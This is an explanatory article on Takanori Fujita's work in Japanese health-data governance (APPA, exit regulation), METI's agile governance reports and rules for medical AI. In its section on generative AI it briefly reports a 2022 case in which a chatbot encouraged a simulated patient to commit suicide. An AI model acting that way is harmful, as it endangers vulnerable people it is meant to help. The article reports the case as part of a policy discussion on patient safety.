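# Takanori Fujita on agile governance, health data and AI regulation in Japan

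## Who is Takanori Fujita, and what connects him to Japan's agile governance reports?

Takanori Fujita (藤田卓仙) is a Japanese scholar of medical law and health policy who trained as both a doctor and a lawyer. He teaches at Keio University's medical school in Tokyo and is a senior fellow of the Tokyo Foundation, a policy research institute. From 2018 he led the health-data project at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan (C4IR Japan). The Forum set up C4IR Japan, a policy centre in Tokyo, with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and a think tank, the Asia Pacific Initiative.

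Agile governance is a model of regulation that METI developed in the same years. Government, business and citizens repeatedly revise both rules and goals instead of fixing them in advance. A METI study group set out the model in two Governance Innovation reports, in 2020 and 2021, and explained it further in a 2022 update. No published list of participants includes Fujita. He is connected to the reports through a few people around him and through the centre where he worked, which METI had co-founded and which also promoted agile governance.

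### Career

Fujita graduated in medicine from the University of Tokyo in 2006 and completed a law degree there in 2011. *ヘルスケアDXに関するグローバルの動向とELSI* (Fujita, 2023), a slide deck on digital health, gives the fullest timeline of the rest of his education and career. He studied clinical genetics at Kyoto University and worked for a health-policy think tank before law school. He joined Keio's medical school as a researcher in 2011, took an endowed associate professorship in healthcare innovation at Nagoya University in 2015, and became a project lead at C4IR Japan in 2018 while keeping a post at Keio.

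Fujita seems to have joined the centre partly by chance. In the World Economic Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), he recalls attending the centre's first healthcare dialogue in August 2018 as an ordinary participant and being asked on stage by the organisers to discuss the governance of health data. Until 2021, he and Seiichiro Yamamoto co-led the project that followed. Its best-known product is Authorized Public Purpose Access (APPA), a model for using personal data for approved public purposes.

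Fujita was a senior research fellow (主席研究員) of the Tokyo Foundation by 2021, although the foundation's *Takanori Fujita*, a profile page last updated in August 2025, gives 2024 as the year he joined. He already uses the title in Fujita (2021), *ワクチンデジタル証明書の本当の意味*, a talk on digital vaccine certificates dated 17 December, and uses it again in the 2023 slides. C4IR Japan still counted him among its full-time staff in June 2023, so perhaps the foundation became his main employer in 2024, but that is a guess.

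The same profile lists him as a specially appointed associate professor in Keio's Department of Health Policy and Management. He also has teaching or project posts at Hokkaido University, Kyoto Prefectural University of Medicine and Nagoya University, and he advises the company Tech Doctor. His six listed areas of expertise are all medical, including medical law, medical data and medical AI.

### What METI's study group thought was wrong with fixed rules

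The reports are framed around Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a human-centred society that closely joins digital and physical systems. It is the fifth stage in a simplified history, after hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information. One of METI's examples of the move from the fourth stage to the fifth is medical. In an information society, a hospital stores an X-ray as a digital record and a doctor reads it. In Society 5.0, software marks the areas that may be diseased, and a surgical robot could in principle operate without a person making the decision.

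The first report, *Governance Innovation* (2020), begins by describing the usual way of regulating an industry. Parliament defines a line of business and lists the duties of its firms. Officials inspect the firms at set intervals, perhaps once a year, and regulators or courts punish those that broke their duties deliberately or through negligence. METI counted more than 240 Japanese laws of this type for particular trades and activities. The study group thought this method suited a society that changes slowly, where people collect the data and make the decisions, and where business stays inside national borders.

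Without those conditions, each stage runs into problems. For rule-making, the group used the example of consumer credit. Japan's Installment Sales Act set a uniform ceiling on card lending based on factors such as income and household size, while newer scoring methods could estimate an individual's creditworthiness from purchase history. Monitoring is difficult because an inspector can look at a boiler but learns little from looking at source code, even when the firm hands it over. Software testers used to check a program against its written specification, but that check is much less useful when the program's parameters change with each new batch of data. Enforcement is difficult because nobody may be able to reconstruct why a deep-learning system produced a harmful output, so a court looking for intent or negligence may find neither.

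The credit example supports METI's complaint about fixed rules, but it also shows that the government could repair such a rule after somebody noticed the problem. According to the report, the Cabinet adopted a bill in March 2020 to let card companies use data-based credit reviews once the minister had certified their methods. METI's complaint must therefore be about how slowly the government makes such repairs and how many a digital economy will need. The study group's chair, the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa, made the complaint in roughly those terms, and in the preface he blamed slow revision partly on a Japanese insistence on making laws without mistakes.

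Yanagawa also pointed out that firms know far more about their own systems than officials do, and that digital technology widens the gap. Yanagawa conceded that this was an old problem, since international bank regulation has long assumed that banks know more than their supervisors. More recently, firms have had to translate laws written in ordinary language into program code, which they do largely out of sight.

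### Goals in the statute, methods in the standards

METI's remedy starts with goal-based law, under which Parliament would state the value a firm must secure, such as safety or fairness, and stop prescribing how to secure it. The group's vice-chair, the legal scholar George Shishido, insisted in a second preface that this was more than deregulation, because the goals would still be law.

An engineer cannot program "fairness", though, so the group wanted non-binding guidelines and standards that engineers could consult when turning a legal goal into code. Firms, officials, experts and users would draw these up together. In METI's design, the goals would be set in hard law, which is binding and enforceable, and much of the method would be left to soft law, which is guidance without legal penalties. METI's 2022 update describes a range between the two, from a company's internal rules through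 contracts and certified standards to regulations that the state enforces. The right mix depends on the risk, and METI accepted that detailed binding rules may still be the better choice for nuclear power plants.

A firm that chooses its own method has to show that the method works, which METI calls "comply and explain". The phrase adapts "comply or explain", the principle in Japan's Corporate Governance Code that lets a company depart from a recommendation if it gives its reasons. Many companies had been complying only formally to avoid having to explain. In a METI survey that the update cites, 50% of responding companies preferred to comply as far as possible rather than explain, and 28% admitted that some of their compliance was only formal. METI wanted firms to declare their own commitments and publish how they were meeting them. The checks on those statements would vary with the risk,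 from a firm's own review to an external audit.

Gas plants are the reports' most concrete example. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, an ordinary plant must stop once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, operators have been able to apply for "super-certified" status, which requires new technology, such as networked sensors and real-time data, and an advanced risk management system. Operators with this status may run a plant for up to eight years without stopping, though inspections continue during that time. METI argued that continuous data can also reveal problems too slight for a person to notice.

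This example still involves a good deal of hard law, since the state sets the entry conditions and grants the certificate. The scheme also predates the first report by three years, so it is better evidence that Japanese regulators could already allow more flexible methods while keeping the same goal than that the whole model works.

### The two cycles

The second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021), gives the model its name and its best-known diagram. METI describes a sequence that any organisation can follow, whether it is a ministry, a company or a community group:

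1. It analyses the conditions and risks it faces.
2. It sets goals in the light of that analysis.
3. It designs a system to meet them. "System" here covers technology, rules and organisation together.
4. It runs the system, monitors it, and discloses to the people affected how it works and what remedies they have.
5. It evaluates the results.

After that, two loops run at once. In the inner loop, people check whether the system is achieving its goals and redesign it if it is not. METI likens this to "plan, do, check, act", a quality management routine. In the outer loop, people keep re-examining the conditions and risks, including changes in other people's rules, and ask whether the goals themselves need revising. The gas plants are an example of the inner loop, because safety remained the goal and only the means of achieving it changed.

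The outer loop, in which a society changes its goals, is the more ambitious part and the harder one to picture. Privacy is probably the clearest example in the 2022 update. It can be read as a right to enough information and choice to give meaningful consent, or as a right to have whoever holds your data manage it properly. A society that moved from the first reading to the second would be changing its goal, which it could not do just by revising consent forms. Fujita's own work on health data centers on much the same choice.

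METI tried to prevent everything from becoming negotiable by ranking the goals, with happiness and liberty at the top, values such as human rights and democracy below them, and concrete objectives at the bottom. The update adds that constitutional values should change only through long deliberation, while the fast cycles are for particular services, such as a network of delivery drones. But METI also expected values worked out locally to rise to the higher levels more often than they do now. The update mostly leaves it to dialogue among the parties to determine who would decide when a value had risen far enough.

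### Can firms escape responsibility?

The model gives businesses the central role. They help write the standards, hold the data and explain their own conduct, and a critic will say they can use all three to escape responsibility when something goes wrong.

Members of the study group had similar worries. The minutes of their fifth meeting, METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会(第5回) 議事録*, record a discussion of what to do after the first report. Shishido said that it was right to treat individuals and communities as players in governance, but that the group still had only weak ideas for strengthening them, and that without this the report would look like a statement of industry's interests. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, said that power was passing to private firms and their programs, and that unless the group discussed how to control it, this would be "just" a debate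 about economic policy. Keita Nishiyama, then a METI director-general, asked who gets a say when a rule specifies only performance, and pointed out that the people who come to a meeting are those who know the available technology.

If anything, the 2020 report had made the problem worse. For accidents involving AI whose behaviour is hard to predict, the group proposed rewarding firms that help investigators "instead of holding a specific individual liable".

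METI's 2022 update proposes a tougher answer, based on firms' incentives. Under current law, sanctions and damages depend on the breach of some duty, so a firm is safest if it complies formally and does nothing more, even when it knows of a risk the rules don't cover. METI suggested strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, for incidents involving highly uncertain products and services. Since that alone might frighten firms away from new products, METI combined it with something like an American deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone prosecution while the company keeps certain promises.

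After an accident, the outcome would depend on two questions: whether anyone could have foreseen the risk, and whether the firm cooperates.

| | Firm cooperates | Firm refuses, or breaks its promises |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risk | It provides information and pays compensation | Prosecution, substantial fines and possible loss of certification |
| Unforeseeable accident | It provides information, assists the investigation and pledges improvements; prosecutors defer the case | Prosecution, substantial fines and possible loss of certification |

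If the accident was unforeseeable, METI would also excuse the firm from paying compensation and have a public fund pay the victims. An investigation committee would examine the accident, and the government would revise its rules or certification criteria based on the findings. The scheme is therefore part of the cycle as well as a punishment, because the firm gets leniency in exchange for information.

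This is a substantive answer to the charge that firms would escape responsibility, because a firm could no longer defend itself by showing that it had followed the rules. But it has at least two weaknesses. The first is the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable risk. METI's text refers to "foreseeable" risk, while the test in the accompanying flow chart is whether the accident lay within the "foreseen" scope. Under the chart's wording, a firm that had looked less hard for dangers would have foreseen fewer of them and would owe less. METI's plan for a shared store of accident data, which insurers or certifiers might run, could help by making it harder for firms to plead ignorance.

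The second is that METI's procedure begins with an accident, and many harms from digital services don't involve one. The update itself cites the former Facebook employee who revealed in 2021 that the company knew its services could harm users and did little about it. No single event in that case would have triggered the procedure, and METI instead drew a lesson about protecting whistle-blowers. The liability scheme was one suggestion from a study group, and METI presented it as an example of a possible mechanism.

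### Who wrote the reports

METI named the people involved in each of the three documents, even the cover illustrator.

| Document | Role of Hiroki Habuka (METI) | Observer from C4IR Japan | Takafumi Ochiai | Takanori Fujita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METI, 2020 | Project lead | Chizuru Suga | Member | Not listed |
| METI, 2021 | Lead author | Chizuru Suga | Member | Not listed |
| METI, 2022 | Lead author | Yoshitaka Yamamuro | Member | Not listed |

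The first report does not list Fujita as a member, observer, member of the secretariat or collaborator. METI's Japanese edition lists the same participants, and 藤田卓仙 is not among them. Neither "Fujita" nor "APPA" appears in the 2022 update, and neither 藤田卓仙 nor APPA appears in the minutes of the fifth meeting. Fujita's 2023 slides include two pages of his posts and committees, down to the ethics boards of individual companies, but do not mention METI's study group. Both pages end with "and others", so the omission is not conclusive. He has probably talked to the people who wrote the reports, but these documents record no contribution from him, so they don't support citing him as an author of the model.

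C4IR Japan has solid institutional ties to the study group. Suga came to the centre from METI, headed it from 2018 to 2021, and by the 2022 update was back at the ministry as director of the division that ran the study group. Yamamuro succeeded Suga at the centre and took over as observer. Daichi Iwata of the electronics company NEC, a member of the study group throughout, is also listed among the centre's fellows. Several members came from Keio, but from economics, law and systems design rather than Fujita's medical school.

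Inside the centre, agile governance and health data were separate projects. The World Economic Forum's anniversary volume credits the agile governance project to Teruka Sumiya, who joined in 2020 at Suga's request and worked with METI volunteers and Hitachi on a white paper about trust and governance. In the same volume, Yamamuro describes urging the digital minister in August 2021 to act on the centre's ideas, including a review of regulations from the analogue era. Late that year the government made agile governance one of five principles for digital reform, but in a narrower sense that covers only regulation. These are the centre's own claims about its influence, and they give Fujita no part in the agile governance work. His chapter in the volume is about health data and does not use the phrase "agile governance", though he thanks the centre's other projects for their collaboration.

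The closest personal link is probably Ochiai, a partner at the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, who sat on the study group for all three documents and also contributed to the APPA papers. At the fifth meeting, Ochiai raised the problem of what to do when one person's refusal can block a project that many others want. APPA addresses a similar problem where the use of health data depends on each individual's consent. But Ochiai's examples were broadcasting, combined transport services and rebuilding apartment blocks, and the minutes record no mention of health data.

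## How does he propose to govern health data?

Fujita proposes regulating how health data is used and relying less on each patient's consent. He and his co-authors have developed two versions of this idea. At C4IR Japan he worked on APPA, which lets an authorised reviewer open data for public purposes that society has agreed on, without each person's consent. At the Tokyo Foundation he has argued for "exit regulation" (出口規制), which applies the main check when somebody uses the data rather than when a clinic collects it.

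### Why not just ask patients?

Japanese law treats most medical information as sensitive, so a hospital generally needs a patient's consent before it passes records to anyone else. For ordinary care, officials assume the patient has consented implicitly. The consent requirement is a bigger obstacle to secondary use, which means using the data for purposes such as research rather than the care it was collected for.

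In the World Economic Forum's *Resetting Data Governance* (2021), Fujita and four other lead authors listed problems with making consent the default. Children and people with dementia may be unable to give it. Healthy adults may not understand a complicated request, and people who receive many requests get tired of reading them. Collecting consent also takes time and money, which leaves researchers with less data. Fujita and his co-authors cited experts who regard consent as a way to prevent improper handling of data, and not necessarily as essential to a person's autonomy. If those experts are right, another safeguard could prevent improper handling instead.

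Fujita returned to the problem in a Tokyo Foundation study of local health care that ran until March 2025. In *地域に根ざした医療DXの実装に向けた人材開発に関する政策提言*, he, Kubota and colleagues examined the regional networks through which hospitals and clinics share patient records. Japan has more than 200 of these networks. Many are short of money and staff, and consent forms add to the work. In 2020 the health ministry circulated examples of how to obtain consent. A survey by the Japan Medical Association's research institute found that 96.4% of the networks knew of the examples and 60.1% of those thought the method was good, but only 49.7% were using it. Fujita and colleagues suspect that staff thought they had to obtain and record new consent for each episode of care, even where implied consent was enough. If so, unclear guidance causes part of the problem, and the ministry could clarify it without giving up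 consent.

Using data freely has its own problems. In 2019 Google was gathering the records of tens of millions of patients of Ascension, an American hospital chain, on its cloud service. Nobody had told the patients, and the project drew heavy criticism. Governments can lose trust in the same way. Writing in 2021, Fujita and his co-authors thought that Asian states had shown during COVID-19 how useful data can be and how easily "public interest" could become an excuse for surveillance.

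### How APPA works

C4IR Japan introduced the model in the World Economic Forum paper *APPA* in January 2020. The team compared existing ways of governing data and found that most favoured one party: the individuals the data describe, the companies and other bodies that hold the data, or the state. The team wanted APPA to balance all three interests, though not necessarily with equal weight.

The 2021 paper turned the idea into a flow chart for anyone who wants to use data. They check whether the data contain personal information, whether the people concerned have given appropriate consent, whether the use is already on a "whitelist" of approved uses (including those that a law permits), and whether it meets the APPA criteria. The chart also provides for review by an authorised third party, such as a research ethics board or a privacy commission.

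The criteria come under three principles, which a reviewer should take in this order:

| Principle | What the data user has to show |
|---|---|
| True public interest | The expected benefit; why the data are essential to it; why the project is feasible and better than the alternatives; a consensus in the group concerned, which need not be unanimous |
| Reasonable means | That each stage of use fits the stated purpose; enough detail for outsiders to check; who is responsible; adequate security; a prompt response to misuse |
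| Social agreement | The risks to individuals and how to minimise them; that data holders do not exploit their stronger position; what data holders gain; who brings the parties together; a legal basis or a suitable body such as a third-party committee |

APPA is stricter than current practice in some ways. Fujita and his co-authors did not think that anonymising personal data should be enough to let companies or states use it freely. They also considered broad consent, where a patient agrees in advance to something like "the development of medical treatment", insufficient on its own. A reviewer would still have to apply the criteria to the particular use.

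The framework still leaves a lot to judgement, though. In a test case from Fujita and his co-authors, a company wants to study whether "nudges", or gentle prompts, persuade people to get vaccinated. Asking for consent first could change how people respond to the prompts and spoil the study. Fujita and his co-authors thought that, where there was social agreement, the company might collect the data first and analyse them after getting consent. They also thought that full anonymisation could stop a government from giving people more precise help. They acknowledged that the framework would not answer every concern about such a study, and that somebody would have to verify the effects of vaccination separately.

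They were less definite about who should authorise a purpose. They gave three possibilities:

- In a pandemic, an international body such as the World Health Organization could review how countries use shared data.
- Within a country, a law could create a permit authority, as Finland did with Findata. The authors wanted an independent body, such as a privacy commission, to be able to intervene.
- Where technology changes quickly, industry could write standards that have some legal backing. This is a form of co-regulation, in which businesses write detailed rules within a framework that the state sets and backs. The authors called this option "agile governance".

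In each case the reviewer would need enough authority to enforce its decisions. Reviewing every case by hand could overwhelm it, so the authors suggested automating decisions as far as possible and letting anyone who loses out object.

### A checklist for towns

Fujita was the lead author of a more practical document, the World Economic Forum's *Toolkit for Personal Health Records and Data Use by Municipalities* (2022). A personal health record is a digital record that people can use to view and manage their own health information. Eight Japanese cities and Niigata Prefecture made suggestions for the toolkit, which has six principles:

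1. Residents have a say over their data and benefit from the project.
2. The town protects privacy and is open about how it uses the data.
3. Different systems can exchange data, and the public can see the results.
4. The service leaves nobody out.
5. Any wider use of the data produces public value in a just way.
6. The service can keep running in an emergency and over the long term.

Each one has a list of questions that a town can use to score a company's proposal and an ethics board can use to review it. Some come straight from APPA, such as whether access without consent is limited to public purposes that society has agreed on. Others deal with everyday ways local projects fail: whether residents can use the service without a particular device, whether the town can easily move its data to another system, and whether the project will survive when the subsidy ends. Fujita and his co-authors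 also advised towns to assess privacy risks before launch and to hold briefing sessions for residents during planning.

A project does not have to satisfy every item, and the toolkit sets no minimum score. That makes sense for towns with different needs, but a town could accept a proposal that does badly on the question about consent because it does well on cost.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 gave the centre an urgent case for APPA. In the World Economic Forum's *Answering key data governance questions raised by COVID-19* (May 2020), Fujita and six contributors from the centre pointed out that many countries allow exceptions to privacy rules in an emergency, but often without defining how, when and for whom, so officials were having to decide as they went along. The article contrasted a voluntary questionnaire on LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app, with the health codes that residents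 of some Chinese cities had to show on their phones to enter shops. More than 25 million of LINE's 83 million users had taken part, and the company shared their answers with health authorities.

Fujita also proposed APPA as a way to deal with the privacy problems raised by apps that warn people of contact with an infected person. He thought such apps could be powerful. The proposal appeared in the World Economic Forum article *A new data governance model for contact tracing*, which is also listed under his colleague Masako Okamoto.

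Japan's own app, by contrast, depended on users' permission and used Bluetooth to record encrypted data when they came close to each other, as Medical Xpress' *Japan urges citizens to install virus-tracking app* (2020) reported on the eve of its launch in June. The Japan Times (2020) had reported in May that some critics expected the app to be more of a comfort than a real help in tracing infections. Because the app depended on consent, it could not show whether APPA would work.

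*Assessing the governance of digital contact tracing in response to COVID-19*, a survey of several countries, gives some support to Fujita's view of the problem. It identified two approaches and criticised both, one for protecting privacy at the expense of public health and the other for sacrificing transparency and accountability. This is evidence that governments needed a better approach, but it doesn't show that APPA would have been one. In 2021 Fujita and his co-authors raised the hardest case themselves, asking whether a government agency should be able to use whatever data it needs to impose or lift restrictions on citizens. They left the answer to a process involving many parties, including international organisations.

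### Exit regulation

By the time of the Tokyo Foundation study, Fujita was describing a choice between "entry regulation", which depends on consent when data are collected and shared, and exit regulation. He and his colleagues combine exit regulation with decentralised storage. Records would mostly stay with hospitals, clinics and patients, and a central index would list where each person's records are so that a doctor could see them together on one screen. Fujita and his colleagues suggest a mix of roughly 80% decentralised and 20% centralised, with central databases for special purposes such as registers of rare diseases.

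The checks would come at several points:

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | An assessment of the effects on privacy, ideally alongside the value of the project | A research ethics committee or data access committee |
| During use | Access to the minimum data necessary, with a log of every access | The system, with logs that patients can inspect |
| Afterwards | Regular audits with published results | An outside body |

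The name "exit regulation" is therefore a little misleading, because the most important check takes place after collection but *before* anyone uses the data.

Decentralised storage improves security because a break-in at one hospital exposes only that hospital's records, but it makes common rules harder to enforce. Fujita and colleagues report that some American hospitals in decentralised networks have been reluctant to share data, and that a doctor in an emergency may have to wait while the system queries several hospitals.

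A health ministry working group had already moved partly in this direction. In 2023 it proposed that hospitals register three types of document and six types of information, including allergies and prescriptions, on a national service without asking patients. Patients would give consent through a card reader at the clinic when a doctor wanted to view the information. Fujita and colleagues go further and want registration in the regional networks to require no consent. They would also like important databases run by medical societies to be able to operate without always needing consent.

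### An illustrative example

A hypothetical case shows how the three approaches differ. A town wants to combine clinic and insurance records to predict which older residents are likely to fall, so that nurses can visit them.

Under **individual consent**, the town writes to every older resident to ask for permission. Some don't reply, and others have dementia and may be unable to give valid consent, though they are probably among the people most likely to fall. As a result, the town's model is trained mostly on data from healthier residents.

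Under APPA, the town first has to show that preventing falls is a public purpose that residents accept. It also has to show that it needs the records, since a simple questionnaire might do just as well. It then explains its methods, says who is responsible, gives the clinics a reason to take part and submits the plan to an ethics board. If the board approves, the town can include residents who never answered the letter. An insurer that wanted the same predictions to raise premiums should fail at the first step, because the benefit would go to the insurer rather than to society as a whole.

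Under **exit regulation**, the records stay where they are. A data access committee assesses the analysis plan in advance, the system logs each access, and auditors later check whether anyone has used the predictions for another purpose.

In early 2025 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission proposed allowing personal data to be used without consent for statistics and some AI development, provided that the results no longer relate to particular people. Fujita and colleagues welcomed this. The proposal might let the town train its model, but the project's main purpose is to give nurses a list of named residents to visit, which does relate to particular people. The town would need consent or another legal basis to produce that list.

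### Does this weaken consent?

Authorized Public Purpose Access (APPA) is a backdoor around consent, at least for people who would refuse. Fujita and his co-authors denied this in the World Economic Forum's 2021 paper. They would permit use without consent only for purposes that society had authorised democratically, and people would keep access to their data and the right to challenge its use. They also argued that "pro forma consent" does not protect anyone's rights. That is a good argument against forms that patients sign without understanding, but it doesn't help a patient who understands the request and says no.

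An opt-out is the obvious compromise, but it is hard to tell how far Fujita and colleagues want patients to be able to refuse the use of their data. They recount that the first draft of the EU's European Health Data Space law controlled data at the point of use without requiring consent, and that legislators later added an opt-out. In their conclusion they prefer something closer to the first draft for Japan, but in their opening chapter they recommend opt-outs or electronic consent management as a way to win public support.

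Fujita and colleagues also read the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, as permitting exit regulation. The 2024 revision lets researchers reuse stored data without consent if an ethics committee approves and consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain. This permits a version of exit regulation, but as an exception, and it does not support skipping consent when researchers could easily ask patients.

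### What if the reviewers are careless, or captured?

The 2021 paper acknowledges that ethics committee members often lack clear criteria and expertise in data, that commercial considerations increasingly affect their decisions, and that researchers may not know which committee's approval they need. It offers its own criteria as a partial remedy and warns against relying entirely on any third party. It argues that outsiders should always be able to criticise a project, because the project's backers can always argue that it is necessary.

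Fujita and colleagues later added independent audits and a governing board that includes government, private and medical representatives, but they still give the crucial assessment to ethics committees or similar bodies. Audits would help with carelessness but would do less about capture if the auditors and committee members came from the same small circle of institutions that want the data. The proposal has no detailed rule about who may appoint them.

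### What if harm appears only after use?

Fujita's design already addresses much of this concern. The privacy assessment happens beforehand, and decentralised storage limits how much data one breach can expose. But an assessment cannot identify every risk, and nobody can make leaked medical information secret again.

A system that relaxes initial controls on data therefore needs serious consequences for misuse. The proposal is weaker on this point, because Fujita and colleagues call for penalties but leave open whether fines are the right kind. They consider it too early to introduce administrative fines, lawsuits by consumer groups to stop misuse, or a collective scheme for compensating victims, though they want the government to keep studying these measures. Removing the consent requirement before settling the penalties seems risky.

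### The link with agile governance

Fujita draws this link himself, though only in co-authored texts. In 2021, he and his co-authors named agile governance as one way to run APPA. They also planned to collect cases, keep checking whether the three interests remained balanced, and leave the arrangements open to criticism. The 2022 toolkit mentions agile governance only in a footnote, as one of the Digital Agency's principles.

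Fujita discusses agile governance most clearly in the Tokyo Foundation report, where he and his colleagues call it indispensable to digital health care and want exit regulation to come with a way to update rules quickly. They define agile governance as revising rules when circumstances change. METI's broader model also calls for people to revise their goals. APPA arguably involves something similar, since a society has to keep deciding which public purposes justify using people's data, but Fujita and his co-authors do not make the comparison.

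## What rules does he want for medical AI?

Fujita wants the rules for a medical AI system to depend on what it does and who relies on it. In 2020 he and two co-authors sorted these systems into six types. By 2025 he and his Tokyo Foundation colleagues wanted the government to turn the industry's voluntary guidelines into co-regulation and to review medical laws. They also wanted to make a final check by a doctor or care professional compulsory.

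### Six types of medical AI

In 2019 Fujita, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and Katsue Nagakura of the medical news site m3.com ran a series of seminars for doctors, engineers and officials. Existing schemes for classifying medical AI mostly ranked it by how well or how independently the technology worked, and some borrowed the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita (2020) thought this left out much of what hospitals and regulators need to know. Their classification, proposed in *医療 AI ソフトウェアシステムの開発と実装を推進するためのタイプ分類の提案*, added the effects on medical staff and patients, and counted the user interface as part of the technology.

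| Type | What the system does | Who makes the medical decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Helps to collect or enter patient information, such as by voice | A doctor |
| B | Offers a second opinion after the doctor has made a judgement | A doctor |
| C | Analyses the case first, and the doctor works from its analysis | A doctor |
| D | Guides a doctor who lacks experience in the field | A doctor, but not a specialist |
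| E | Diagnoses people at a fixed place such as a pharmacy or optician's | The system, with a health worker who is not a doctor |
| F | Diagnoses people anywhere, for example through a phone app | The system alone |

The types need different rules because their mistakes have different consequences. A type B system can be useful without being very accurate, since the doctor has already looked and it only has to catch some of what they missed. But its interface must let the doctor reach an independent judgement. A type C system should be about as accurate as an experienced doctor because its analysis comes first and may influence everything afterwards. Types E and F would need new laws. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Proposal for Type Classification for Building Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an English summary, suggests that each clinical department and medical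 society could use the types to discuss what it should aim for.

Ema and her co-authors chose the word "types" over "levels" after medical staff objected to any suggestion that the field should move towards full automation. They still expected type B to be transitional, and thought truly patient-centred medicine would also need types D, E and F.

They read a December 2018 health ministry notice as ruling out those three in Japan. The notice described AI as a support for medical care and left the final decision to a doctor. That clearly excludes E and F, but it is less clear why it excludes D, where a doctor still decides. C and D differ mainly in how much the doctor knows about the field, so a rule based only on whether a doctor made the decision would treat them the same.

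### One system, several types

EndoBRAIN is software that helps doctors examine colon polyps. During high-magnification endoscopy, it estimates the probability that a polyp is neoplastic, the kind that can become cancer. It was the first software of its kind approved in Japan, at the end of 2018, according to the Japan Medical Association's committee report on clinical AI, *AI に関する臨床的課題と生命倫理について* (2026).

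Ema and colleagues put EndoBRAIN in type C because the doctor sees its estimate during the examination. If a specialist judged the polyp first and then used the software as a double check, the same program would be type B. If a clinic without a specialist relied on it, it would arguably be type D. It could hardly become type F, because patients cannot perform the examination themselves. Approving the software therefore addresses only part of the risk, which also depends on how a clinic uses it.

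The hopes and risks are greatest for Type D. Ema and her co-authors thought it could bring specialist care to places without specialists. But in the Japan Medical Association's report, Masahiro Jinzaki, vice-director of Keio University Hospital, says non-specialists may accept a false alarm and order more tests, while specialists have little need for AI in their own field. Fewer than half of the doctors at his hospital use its image-reading AI. He does think such software is more useful in endoscopy, where it has one organ and one task, than in CT scans covering several organs.

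### Do patients trust it?

A 2020 study by Fujita, Yokoi, Eguchi and Nakayachi found that people trusted AI less than a doctor to make treatment decisions. In their 2025 report, Fujita and colleagues still listed distrust, along with inaccurate and invented answers, among the reasons Japanese health care was slow to adopt generative AI.

The newer evidence they cite is more favourable to AI. In some studies, chatbots scored higher than doctors for the quality and empathy of their answers. Toshihiko Sato, who heads a medical software company, mentions a similar comparison in the Japan Medical Association's report, but warns that a kindly worded answer may still be medically wrong. These studies do not overturn the 2020 result, because a patient who likes a chatbot's manner would not necessarily let it choose a treatment.

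Too much trust in medical AI is also a problem for rule-makers. Sato proposes that systems show their sources, point out what the doctor must check, and log who accepted or rejected each suggestion. An auditor could then examine the log if doctors started approving every suggestion.

### The 2024 paper on generative AI

Fujita's research programme published the Tokyo Foundation's *Three proposals for the use of generative AI in the medical field* in October 2024. In their 2025 report, Fujita and colleagues list it among the programme's results and repeat most of its argument, so he has endorsed the argument at least as a co-author.

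The paper compares approaches in the EU, the UK and Japan. The EU has binding law but also allows rules that businesses write themselves. The UK relies on general principles, and its medicines regulator has AI Airlock, a "sandbox" where developers can try out medical AI under supervision. Japan relies mainly on guidelines, though its law on medicines and medical devices covers some AI software. The researchers thought strict EU rules might spread to other countries, as the EU's privacy rules had.

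Several mistakes in the English version affect this comparison:

- **The UK did not enact an AI (Regulation) Act in 2024.** This was a private member's bill in the House of Lords, and it lapsed when Parliament broke up for that year's general election. It created neither the AI Authority nor the copyright duty that the paper credits to it. The paper also contradicts itself here, since it reports that the British government did not intend to pass a general AI law.
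- **The EU does not prohibit high-risk AI.** It bans a short list of practices and allows high-risk systems that meet certain requirements. Much medical AI falls into the high-risk group, so the paper makes EU law look more hostile to it than it is.
- **One of the UK's five principles is contestability, not "competitiveness".** It means that people can challenge a decision, which matters rather more to a patient.

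The UK Act mentioned in the paper does not exist, so the UK is a purer example of soft law than the paper suggests. This does not weaken the main argument, which is about Japan.

### The three proposals

The researchers first wanted more use cases, or working examples that other hospitals could copy. They cited a January 2024 survey by the Health and Global Policy Institute, Fujita's former think tank, which found high hopes for generative AI in medicine but little use of it. They saw the clearest benefits in reducing paperwork, though software that drafts a discharge summary may invent facts. A more serious failure was reported in 2022, when a chatbot encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide. The researchers also hoped that Japanese developers would use the country's extensive insurance data on older people.

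Later experience mostly supports starting with paperwork. Jinzaki reports that Keio's hospital finds generative AI very useful for summarising records and drafting discharge summaries. But the paper's evidence on medical ability, which was largely that models had passed licensing examinations, is now out of date. In *生成AIは医療現場でどこまで活用されているのか！？*, a talk at a symposium of Japan's device regulator, Kobayashi (2026) cited studies in which models matched doctors on difficult diagnoses and some clinical skills, and a randomised trial in which doctors using GPT-4 did better on complex cases than doctors without it.

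Money is also an obstacle to adopting medical AI. More than 70% of Japanese hospitals are losing money, and few uses of AI have yet improved their finances, according to an article in the medical imaging magazine INNERVISION (2026).

The second proposal was to secure **regional resources**. Rural areas could gain the most from AI because they are short of doctors, but they lack the money, staff and infrastructure to run it. Fujita and his colleagues therefore want regions to share people and systems across at least a whole prefecture. A hospital would start with a project that has worked elsewhere and that its current staff can manage, and universities would teach basic AI skills to future doctors and nurses.

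The third proposal, to develop rules compatible with innovation, requires Fujita and his colleagues to decide how much regulation they want.

### Is this an argument for soft law?

Their argument has two sides. Few hospitals use generative AI yet, so heavy regulation could stop useful products before anyone has tried them. But nobody can enforce Japan's guidelines, and the risk to patients makes some regulation necessary. Following the World Health Organization, they propose separate rules for three groups:

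| Group | What Fujita and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Government | Review the laws on medical devices, medical care and doctors; decide when developers may train AI on public health databases; cooperate internationally on AI that could help bioterrorists |
| Business | Revise the industry's voluntary guidelines and make them part of co-regulation; learn from the advertising rules for cosmetics and foods with approved health claims |
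| Users | Encourage safe and ethical use, since bans are unrealistic; protect patients who might act on wrong information |

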